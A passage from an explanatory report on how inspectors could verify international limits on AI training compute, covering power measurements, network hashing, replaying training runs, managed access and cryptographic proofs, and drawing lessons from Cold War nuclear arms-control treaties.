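Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the real ranges on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the chip runs faster in less precise number formats, which hidden work may use. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid computing equal to at least 41 per cent of declared capacity.

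Under the most favourable conditions, in which the inspector could rerun the declared work and faced fewer unknowns, the limit on secret use fell to 5.9 per cent of capacity. If that result carried over to a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the operator could still use 5,900 of them in secret. Reaching 10^25 FLOP with that capacity would take about seven weeks, and reaching 10^27 would take 13 years.

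### Monitoring the network

Inspectors could also examine the links over which chips exchange results during training. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could answer text queries but not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the links but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider the idea promising but warn that developers are getting better at training across slow connections.

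Cankaya and colleagues' paper, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, proposes recording all data that enter or leave a cluster. Devices on every outside link would calculate hashes of the data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. The inspector would receive only the hashes, but could later pick one and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check them against the declared work.

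An operator might try to smuggle information past the hashes, for instance in the timing of data packets or in spare header fields. The device would therefore release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides help generate. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

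The device is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from getting out, not to prevent the run itself, and the researchers estimate that it would not fully succeed. Because language models choose their words partly at random, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, or fragment of text. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips answering queries at full speed could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would shrink the leak. The design also assumes that someone has closed off every other way for data to leave the building, including radio signals and, presumably, disks that people carry out.

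### Recomputing parts of a training run

Inspectors can test a training record by repeating some of the computation. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run, and small hardware differences would gradually make the two results diverge. *SciCheck* (2026) adds that two runs with the same procedure but different random starting points produce different but equally valid models. But the results should agree over a short stretch from a known starting point, apart from rounding differences.

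The idea of using this to verify international rules on training goes back to Shavit's paper. He adapted a method called proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues had published in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. In Shavit's version, the check has five steps:

1. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights at intervals, along with the settings and the training data in the order used. Together these form a transcript of the run.
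2. The developer gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one account without revealing the contents.
3. Built-in software on each chip occasionally logs a hash of the weights in that chip's memory.
4. The inspectors collect these logs from a random sample of chips and require a transcript that accounts for each one.
5. On a small cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors start from a saved snapshot W_i, rerun the next k training steps and compare their result, W′_(i+k), with the snapshot W_(i+k) that the developer saved.

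The transcript passes if the distance between the two results is smaller than a tolerance ε, chosen to allow for rounding:

‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

Inspectors need the chip logs because a developer could otherwise hand over an accurate transcript of a permitted run and not mention a forbidden one.

One way to cheat is to report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate. A forged transcript, which gives a false account of how training reached the right weights, is harder to prevent. Researchers have already fooled the original proof-of-learning checks, and a state might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training itself. Committing to the training data in advance would make forgery harder, but this is difficult with some kinds of reinforcement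 learning, where the model produces the data during training.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system of this kind and tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It records a compact fingerprint of the model at every update and replays a random selection of updates. A small change to a few weights would show up in the fingerprint. A cheat designed to leave the fingerprint unchanged has to alter many more weights, which makes it easier for a replay to catch. With the system running, training the largest model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

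That system is meant to let researchers prove claims in published papers. Its practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify the program's behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for an academic laboratory, but a government with a large intelligence service is a much more capable opponent.

Other recent systems also recompute or compare small parts of a run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one for customers who pay a company to adapt a model, in which protected hardware repeats selected layers and steps. *OVIG* (2026) compares the corrections calculated during training and tolerates small numerical differences. In principle, a cryptographic proof could cover the whole run without repeating it, but *OVIG* reports that such proofs still require too much computation for routine training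 of large models.

A verified transcript shows that the declared run took place, but inspectors also need to rule out undeclared runs. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which inspectors add up the chip-hours used for verified work and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent, the other 3.6 million could provide about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is too little for a run of 10^25 FLOP in one month, but two months at the same rate would be just enough.

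### What is ready now

Inspectors could start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately, according to the *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work by their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. Inspectors could also interview staff without any new technology, though Baker and colleagues say the value of interviews depends on how well people with something to hide can lie.

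Most of the technical methods need more work. Scher and Thiergart also favour attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to monitor what it does. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Which declared chips are present and whether they stay | Possible almost immediately (MIRI) |
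| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train together | Probably needs minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Power probes | Whether a chip is training or doing undeclared work | Tested on a single chip (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) |
| Hashes of all outside traffic | Whether data entering and leaving match the declared work | A demonstration would take a small team a few months; only a design so far (Cankaya and colleagues) |
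| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether chips did the declared work | One version could take less than two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Rerunning parts of a run | Whether the training record is true | Tested on models with up to 2 billion weights (Liu and Sharma) |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) estimates that, taking the system as a whole, states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they tried immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a data centre that all sides have checked and can use for confidential tests. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the hardware-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

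These judgements come from people who work on verification, and no government has publicly tried to defeat a complete system. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore probably need more intrusive inspections than one signed in five years, which would expose more secrets.

### What site access cannot show

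Inspectors at declared sites cannot see an undeclared one, but their counts may show that chips are missing. If sales records show that a country has received a million chips and inspectors find 900,000, the other 100,000 must be elsewhere or no longer exist. Shavit proposes that governments track every chip from the factory to its owner so that they can make this comparison. Tracking chips already sold is much harder. He warned in 2023 that governments might be unable even to locate some of the hundreds of thousands then in use, and there are now many millions. Finding the missing chips would still require satellites or informants.

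A violator could also divide a run between several declared sites, each apparently too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart use sites of 5,000 chips as an example and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Inspectors also could not establish what exempted chips had done. Shavit would initially exempt some chips because they do scientific work such as climate modelling.

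Other dangerous activities may involve no large training run. As algorithms improve, a smaller run may be enough, and a developer may be able to make an existing model more dangerous with a little further training. Someone can also steal a model. Shavit notes that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Inspectors could account for every chip-hour at a site and still not know that its operator had a copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest that future agreements may have to cover later stages of training and the use of finished models, which would give inspectors much more to check.

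### Recruiting inspectors and updating their methods

An inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for some of its staff. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and says senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Shavit's 232 inspectors would cost about $30 million a year at $130,000 each, or $116 million at $500,000 each. States could probably afford the higher figure, but might find it awkward to pay inspectors several times as much as other international officials.

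Only some inspectors would need rare skills. Technicians could read serial numbers and check seals, while a smaller group of specialists examined training records and designed new tests. Those specialists might be hard to keep even with good pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits staff to seven years and already loses experienced people as a result.

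Inspection methods would also need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have not fundamentally changed. They put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months, so an inspector who stayed seven years could see three to fourteen cycles.

Some methods would become outdated much faster than others. Inspectors could read serial numbers and watch camera footage in much the same way for years, but the baselines for power measurements need regular updating. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor using a baseline recorded in a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. When he left one type of declared work out of the baseline, the monitor flagged all work of that type. A new model or type of chip would presumably require new recordings. An agreement that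 fixed the technical procedures in its text could therefore leave inspectors with outdated methods, unless it also let them make changes without a new treaty.

Shavit sees an advantage in keeping some tests secret, as the IAEA does. A developer has to commit to its transcript before knowing how inspectors will examine it, which makes a forgery riskier. This advantage would shrink if states insisted on approving every new test in advance, as they would with inspection code under Harack's proposal for the United States and China. Shavit also expects the number of chips that inspectors must sample to rise as chips become faster and algorithms more efficient. An inspectorate would then have to keep hiring or concentrate on the largest training runs.

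## What inspection reveals beyond compliance

The more inspectors can see inside a data centre, the harder it is for the operator to cheat, but the more a rival could learn about things unrelated to compliance. Political scientists who study arms control argue that this trade-off has often prevented agreements.

### Why some agreements are impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by settling their disputes on the same terms without the weapons. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they rarely do so, because a state could in principle let the other side look everywhere. Their argument goes as follows:

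- A state will keep an agreement only if cheating would probably come to light.
- When satellites and spies are not enough to detect cheating, the state has to open itself to inspectors, sensors or detailed reporting.
- That access also exposes other things, such as how a base is defended, which would help the other side in a war or an arms race.
- If access exposes too much, the inspecting state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state expects this and refuses.
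- If catching cheats takes more access than a state can safely give, there is no deal.

In their formal model, State B can secretly build up its arms and State A can respond with a war or a build-up of its own. Each round of effort costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If the effort succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which rises when B admits inspectors. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, and G is what a successful build-up would add to B's position. Leaving out the discount on future rounds, B will keep the agreement if:

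[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the expected profit. With the invented values λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 50, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so A must detect at least a third of failed attempts. B needs to admit inspectors only if A's satellites alone detect fewer than that, such as 20 per cent.

There is also an upper limit on access. Suppose that with any access good enough to detect more than 30 per cent of attempts to cheat, A would learn so much about B's defences that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. No level of access would then work for both sides, because deterring B from cheating requires a detection rate of at least 33 per cent. If a less revealing inspection method raised the upper limit to 50 per cent, any rate between 33 and 50 per cent would work. If access revealed nothing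 except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because B could grant more access until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

AI may raise the minimum detection rate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a large enough lead in advanced AI might be lasting and decisive, in which case the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. In the example, raising G from 50 to 80 raises the minimum from 33 to 67 per cent. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state reveals a successful build-up to gain bargaining power, but a government with a powerful forbidden model might prefer to use it quietly. Only monitoring could then expose the violation, which would raise the minimum from 33 to 40 per cent when G is 50.

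### The historical cases

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. The clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly over Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to the office because it was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

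Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

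The Cold War superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman's later work with Tristan Volpe gives more weight to the fact that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The resulting INF Treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower access.

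The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending better inspection methods would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases and judged the danger of inspection largely from what officials believed at the time, and officials can exaggerate. During the INF talks, Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. An AI company or defence ministry could have similar motives for saying its data centres are too secret to inspect.

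### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, classify technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much that monitoring would expose. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies and found a different pattern for each combination of the two.

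| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles from about 1970) | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspections (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | Agreements almost always fail (cyber weapons, drones) |

A large AI data centre is fairly easy to recognise from outside. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical trace. But an operator can switch the same chips from a translation model to a military one within minutes, without changing the building. Few technologies can be converted from civilian to military use faster, and Vaynman and Volpe count speed of conversion as part of distinguishability.

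A compute threshold partly avoids this difficulty, because inspectors have to establish the size of a training run, not its purpose. But the integration problem remains because, as Daley notes, one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A visit to a nuclear reactor, by contrast, reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which Vaynman and Volpe think helps explain why states accept IAEA inspections. An IAEA for AI would therefore ask states to expose more than the IAEA does.

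Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail, but they did not test AI, and their 24 cases exclude components such as microprocessors. Daley places large training clusters between missile silos, which are big and fixed, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley's view seems the better one if the compute threshold is high.

Governments could also limit how much unrelated information inspectors see by keeping AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. This would not help much if the armed forces rented chips in a civilian data centre.

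### What an inspector could learn

Chip counts would reveal a country's total computing capacity, and perhaps how it got the chips. If inspectors in China recorded serial numbers and the US government obtained the list, US officials could identify smuggled Nvidia chips and trace the distributors who first bought them. A count of Huawei's chips would also be a better guide to Chinese production than any outside estimate. China would probably regard both disclosures as serious losses, even if it had complied with every limit on training.

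Daley lists other things a monitor might learn, including how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Records of chip failures would show how reliable the equipment is. A rival could use this information to choose which components to restrict or sabotage.

Inspectors might also discover which sites do military work. The location of a large data centre is hardly a secret, but if inspectors learned which hall served the armed forces, their reports could help an enemy choose targets.

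The most valuable commercial secrets are in the training records. Rerunning part of a training run, as Shavit proposes, requires the files, not just their hashes. Someone who copied the final snapshot of the weights would have the model.

Even very limited answers can reveal more when combined. Suppose inspectors know that a run used between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and may ask only whether it exceeded a threshold they choose. That range contains about ten doublings, so four well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to estimate the run's size to within a factor of two. An agreement could prevent this by allowing only one question about one fixed threshold. Daley adds that a series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when analysts combine them with satellite images and information about hiring and publications. A rival could also store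 the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

### How doubt leads to demands for more access

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that these problems worsen one another. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them. A government that fears leaks restricts what the monitors can see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use the doubt to argue for a stricter standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of leaks. Better AI tools intensify this cycle because they help monitors both detect violations and extract secrets from the same data.

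His historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than technical findings. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

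Daley's argument is conceptual, and one failed negotiation does not show that the cycle is hard to escape. In the INF talks, the United States eventually reduced its demands for access because it would have had to admit Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The United States and China both have advanced laboratories to protect, so the same restraint might apply to them. That restraint would be weaker in a multilateral agreement, because a country with no large data centres could demand very intrusive inspections and expose almost nothing of its own.

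Daley proposes two ways to slow the cycle, but does not expect to break it. One is to design checks that separate evidence of compliance from other information, and to let the inspected state audit what the monitors collected and kept. The other is to test possible methods of cheating before they become the subject of political dispute, using scenarios both sides have accepted in advance.

### Managed access

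Under managed access, the two sides agree on where inspectors may go and what they may examine. The INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent. Its inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they did this with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Coe and Vaynman also report that American negotiators devised a factory sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

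Managed access works best when the evidence inspectors need and the secrets the host is protecting are in different places, or when an instrument can separate them. In Iraq, both were often in the same office. Managed access also assumes that the host will not use the limits on inspection to hide a violation. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could conceal some missiles under the narrower inspections, but they judged the risk acceptable.

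A host cannot easily limit what human inspectors observe. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman compares an inspector with a fixed camera. The host can set the camera's resolution and direction, but cannot stop an inspector from looking around or remembering what she sees. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and both governments quietly accepted this.

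This danger is probably smaller in a data centre than in a weapons factory, because someone walking past a rack may notice the cabling and cooling but cannot see the calculations. The instruments that would detect a forbidden training run are also the ones most likely to expose secrets, so limiting what they record matters more than restricting inspectors' movements.

Another option is to inspect fewer sites. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites this as a reason to inspect only the largest AI clusters. That would spare most companies, but it assumes smaller clusters do not matter, which is reasonable only if the compute threshold is high.

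### Automated checks

Software could examine the sensitive files and report to inspectors only whether the operator had complied. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes such a system for rival states, based on hashed recordings of network traffic. The other side picks recordings at random, and the operator loads them into a sealed computer system with no outside connection. This system checks the recordings and releases only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on.

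Such a system needs hardware that neither side has rigged. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay, in decades of arms control talks the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust, though each trusted its own chips. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to repeat the important calculations on separate equipment and compare the results. He would still rely on guards, cameras and inspections to prevent tampering.

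Errors could undermine the promise of minimal disclosure. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch might come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray, and he wants the parties to agree on steps that each disclose more until they find the cause. If false alarms were common, disclosures meant to be exceptional would become routine. A hostile government might exaggerate alarms to see more. The paper is a working draft that asks for criticism, and Cankaya says its treatment of threats needs more work.

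Harack reports at least one small demonstration of the general idea, in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The participants were cooperating, so the exercise is weak evidence of how the method would stand up to a hostile intelligence service. Daley gives the same warning about research that reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks.

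Harack also points out that inspectors may have secrets. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the test in advance can prepare for it. But a host that cannot read the test's code has less assurance that the code will not leak anything. Harack proposes a neutral data centre to protect both sides, though both would have to trust it.

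Similar checks might work even for military AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests fitting monitoring devices to the chips in military data centres with no outside connection, so that only short statements of compliance leave the site. Those statements would not cover data centres without the devices.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and Anna wants to prove to him that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. When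 she is right every time, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he doesn't know which ball is which colour.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would prove that a training run stayed below the threshold without revealing the data or the model. The title of a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, states the optimistic view. The amount of computation that *OVIG* reports is still an obstacle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) says that researchers have found limits on how quickly anyone can check certain computations that consult an outside source, even when privacy does not matter. Those limits may not apply to a training run.

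Even if the cost came down, a proof about one run would not rule out others. Inspectors would also need a complete list of chips and some record of how they were used, and both would disclose more information. The mathematics limits only what someone can learn from the proof itself, so a rival could still gather information by monitoring the building's power supply. As Daley says, no proof can determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

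### Inspectors from a neutral body

A multilateral inspectorate could examine everything and tell governments only whether each state had complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security. But the inspectorate would have to be willing to report a powerful state's violations and able to keep spies out. Keeping spies out would be hard, since the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

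The inspectors would also be citizens of particular countries. Vaynman and Volpe report that in 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But the officials recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, making an attack less likely. States with AI data centres might also value that reassurance if a rival suspected them of preparing something dangerous.

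With more member states, more governments might try to place spies in the inspectorate. But Cankaya suggests that inspectors from diverse backgrounds could watch one another, which is easier for an international body than for a single rival state. The inspectorate would still have to protect its own computers. Storing every major laboratory's training records in one place would make it a very attractive target, so it would be safer to leave the records with their owners.

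Secrecy also reduces what inspection adds to national monitoring, because a government that learns only that a data hall complied cannot use the inspectors' chip count to correct its own estimates. Member governments have to rely more on the inspectorate's judgement the more carefully it protects the host's secrets.

### Monitoring without consent

Monitoring from outside does not require a country to admit foreign inspectors to any site. Vaynman argues that agreements that rely only on such monitoring avoid the trade-off because they create no new danger. A satellite that photographs a data centre to check an agreement would probably have photographed it anyway.

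Under national verification, the watched state has no say in what the other side collects. It cannot choose the satellite's resolution or demand that an intelligence service delete old files. An intercepted message might reveal a laboratory's training methods along with the size of a run, and no sealed computer would filter the methods out. Managed access at least lets the host negotiate what inspectors see. Daley notes that rules for inspectors do not restrict what intelligence services infer from other sources, so a state that accepts inspection is usually exposed to both inspectors and intelligence services.

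Concealment, such as encrypting messages or covering equipment, may protect a state's legitimate secrets, but it also makes violations harder to find, and rivals may respond by asking for inspectors. An agreement that forbids such concealment makes outside monitoring easier but reduces secrecy somewhat, even if no inspector enters a building.

The exposure is also unequal. The United States and China can watch each other, while a small state with a large data centre may be visible to both but unable to watch either. Because outside monitoring usually reveals little about what the chips are computing, states that want a rule on large training runs may have to choose between accepting more doubt about compliance and admitting inspectors.

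## How arms control treaties combined inspection with national monitoring

Since 1945, arms control negotiators have repeatedly had to choose between accepting doubt about compliance and admitting inspectors. In some treaties they limited only what satellites could check, while in later ones they mostly used satellites and inspectors together.

### Limits that satellites could check

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and SALT I, an interim agreement, barred both sides from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance only by national technical means, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*.

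Article XII of the ABM Treaty, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972), has three parts:

- Each side uses its own technical means to check compliance, in keeping with international law.
- Neither side interferes with the other's means.
- Neither side deliberately conceals things in a way that impedes those means, but neither has to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

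Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the treaty with setting a precedent by openly accepting national monitoring and banning interference with it. The treaty also created a commission where either side could raise ambiguous activity or accidental interference. Governments gave the commission information voluntarily, and it could not send inspectors.

The negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. A missile defence area around a capital could have at most 100 launchers within a radius of 150 kilometres, and its radars had to be in no more than six small complexes. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The United States had detected a serious violation by national means, without inspectors, but the matter was not settled until the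 Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989.

SALT I put no limit on warheads. A satellite can count missile silos but cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. It is hard to know how far this limitation shaped the agreement. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, President Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse inspection. A government that wants to keep a weapon can therefore use verification as an excuse for not banning it, and the same could happen with AI.

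A treaty that capped the number or size of AI data centres could work much as SALT I did, because large sites are visible and analysts can estimate their power. A compute threshold for training runs would be much harder to check this way, because what the chips are computing is as well hidden as the warheads inside missiles were.

A concealment ban with the ABM Treaty's exception for current practices would probably allow data centres to have roofs and companies to encrypt their messages for ordinary commercial reasons. It might still stop a state from covering cooling equipment that had always stood in the open.

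### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They kept the clauses on national technical means from earlier treaties and added an exchange of data on where the missiles were. Inspectors then visited the listed bases to check the data and watched the missiles being destroyed.

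The most unusual arrangement was at Votkinsk in Russia, where thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory for thirteen years. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, they watched every truck leaving the factory to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Satellites could photograph the trucks but not their contents. Because every new missile had to pass through the factory gate, the Americans also did not have to search the rest of the country for missiles made there.

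Another provision made satellites more useful without requiring an inspector's visit. Either side could ask the other to open the roofs of certain missile garages and move the missiles into the open, which it had to do within six hours. A similar measure might help with AI. If a state claimed to have shut down a data hall, a rival could ask it to leave the cooling off when a thermal satellite was overhead. This would show only that the hall was idle at that moment, and only if thermal imaging works as well on data centres as its makers hope.

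START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. Mayhew and colleagues describe its verification rules as by far the most detailed up to then, with a 74-page inspection protocol. Besides visits and monitoring at factories, the two sides showed each other their weapons at exhibitions. An analyst who knows a missile's exact dimensions can presumably recognise it more reliably in a satellite image.

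The New START treaty counted deployed warheads, which two former directors of the American inspection agency say is impossible without inspectors, in Defense One's *Don't Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct*. Early visits confirmed each side's declared stocks, and later ones sampled the changes. Inspectors could not be everywhere, but any declared weapon could be checked. The directors also say that visits sometimes disproved the worst estimates of what the other side had. They had spent years running inspections and were arguing for the extension of New START, so they are not neutral, but the warhead count is a strong example of what inspections add.

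Satellites, in turn, can make the declarations more valuable. Once a state has listed every site where it keeps a certain missile, a photograph of that missile anywhere else is evidence of a violation, though it might mean nothing without the list. An AI agreement could similarly require states to declare every AI data centre above, say, 10 megawatts. A satellite image of an undeclared one would then be evidence of a breach, whatever its chips were computing. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a UN handbook on verification, says that having more sources of information also helps deterrence, because a violator can be less sure of escaping detection.

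Inspections under the INF Treaty lapsed after both sides had destroyed their missiles, so when the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence. Russia made its own accusations, the treaty's commission could not resolve the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should raise such concerns early and in private, because positions harden once a dispute is public. The last nuclear arms treaty between the two countries has since expired, and they have not replaced it.

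Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest bilateral systems had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record would not include undiscovered violations.

Inspection at Votkinsk worked because missiles are large and came out of a few factories. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the factories that make advanced chips, where inspectors could count the chips before they shipped. Production is concentrated enough for this, but most of it is in Taiwan, which neither the United States nor China could open to inspectors by signing a treaty between themselves. Chips are also far easier than missiles to hide in a shipment.

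Inspectors at a data centre's gate could watch for chips entering and leaving. They would also have to monitor the network connections, because the result of a forbidden training run could be sent out over a cable. The recording devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose for those connections would serve the same purpose as the gate inspections at Votkinsk.

Baker also finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that states can expand quickly. START I came 19 years after SALT I, though, and states may not have that long if the computation used in training keeps doubling every six months.

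### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union and the United States could not agree whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, so in 1963 they settled for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. According to Mayhew and colleagues, they relied only on national means to verify compliance.

The value of each inspection depended on how well states could choose the site. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seismic instruments recorded 60 unexplained tremors a year in one country, and that one of them was a secret test. If inspectors picked tremors at random, three visits would give a 5 per cent chance of reaching the right one, and seven visits about 12 per cent. If satellites and other intelligence narrowed the list to ten, the chances would be 30 and 70 per cent. Better national monitoring can therefore make inspections more valuable instead of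 replacing them.

The same arithmetic applies to challenge inspections of AI sites. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres in the world above 0.1 megawatts, so a quota of seven visits a year would be almost useless without good leads.

The Americans also wanted a workable system of control before they promised to disarm, while the Soviets wanted the promise first. During the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still alive. SIPRI suggests that an American delegate might have answered that shooting the bear could be a waste of time unless someone knew how to preserve the skin. AI verification researchers are following the American order, designing checks for a treaty that no government has yet proposed to sign.

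SIPRI reports that 20 of 22 American verification proposals in one historical sample included intrusive measures, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones. Both sides sometimes made proposals they expected the other to reject, so these counts are a poor guide to what either would have accepted, although they fit the common view that the Americans cared more about inspection.

### The comprehensive test ban

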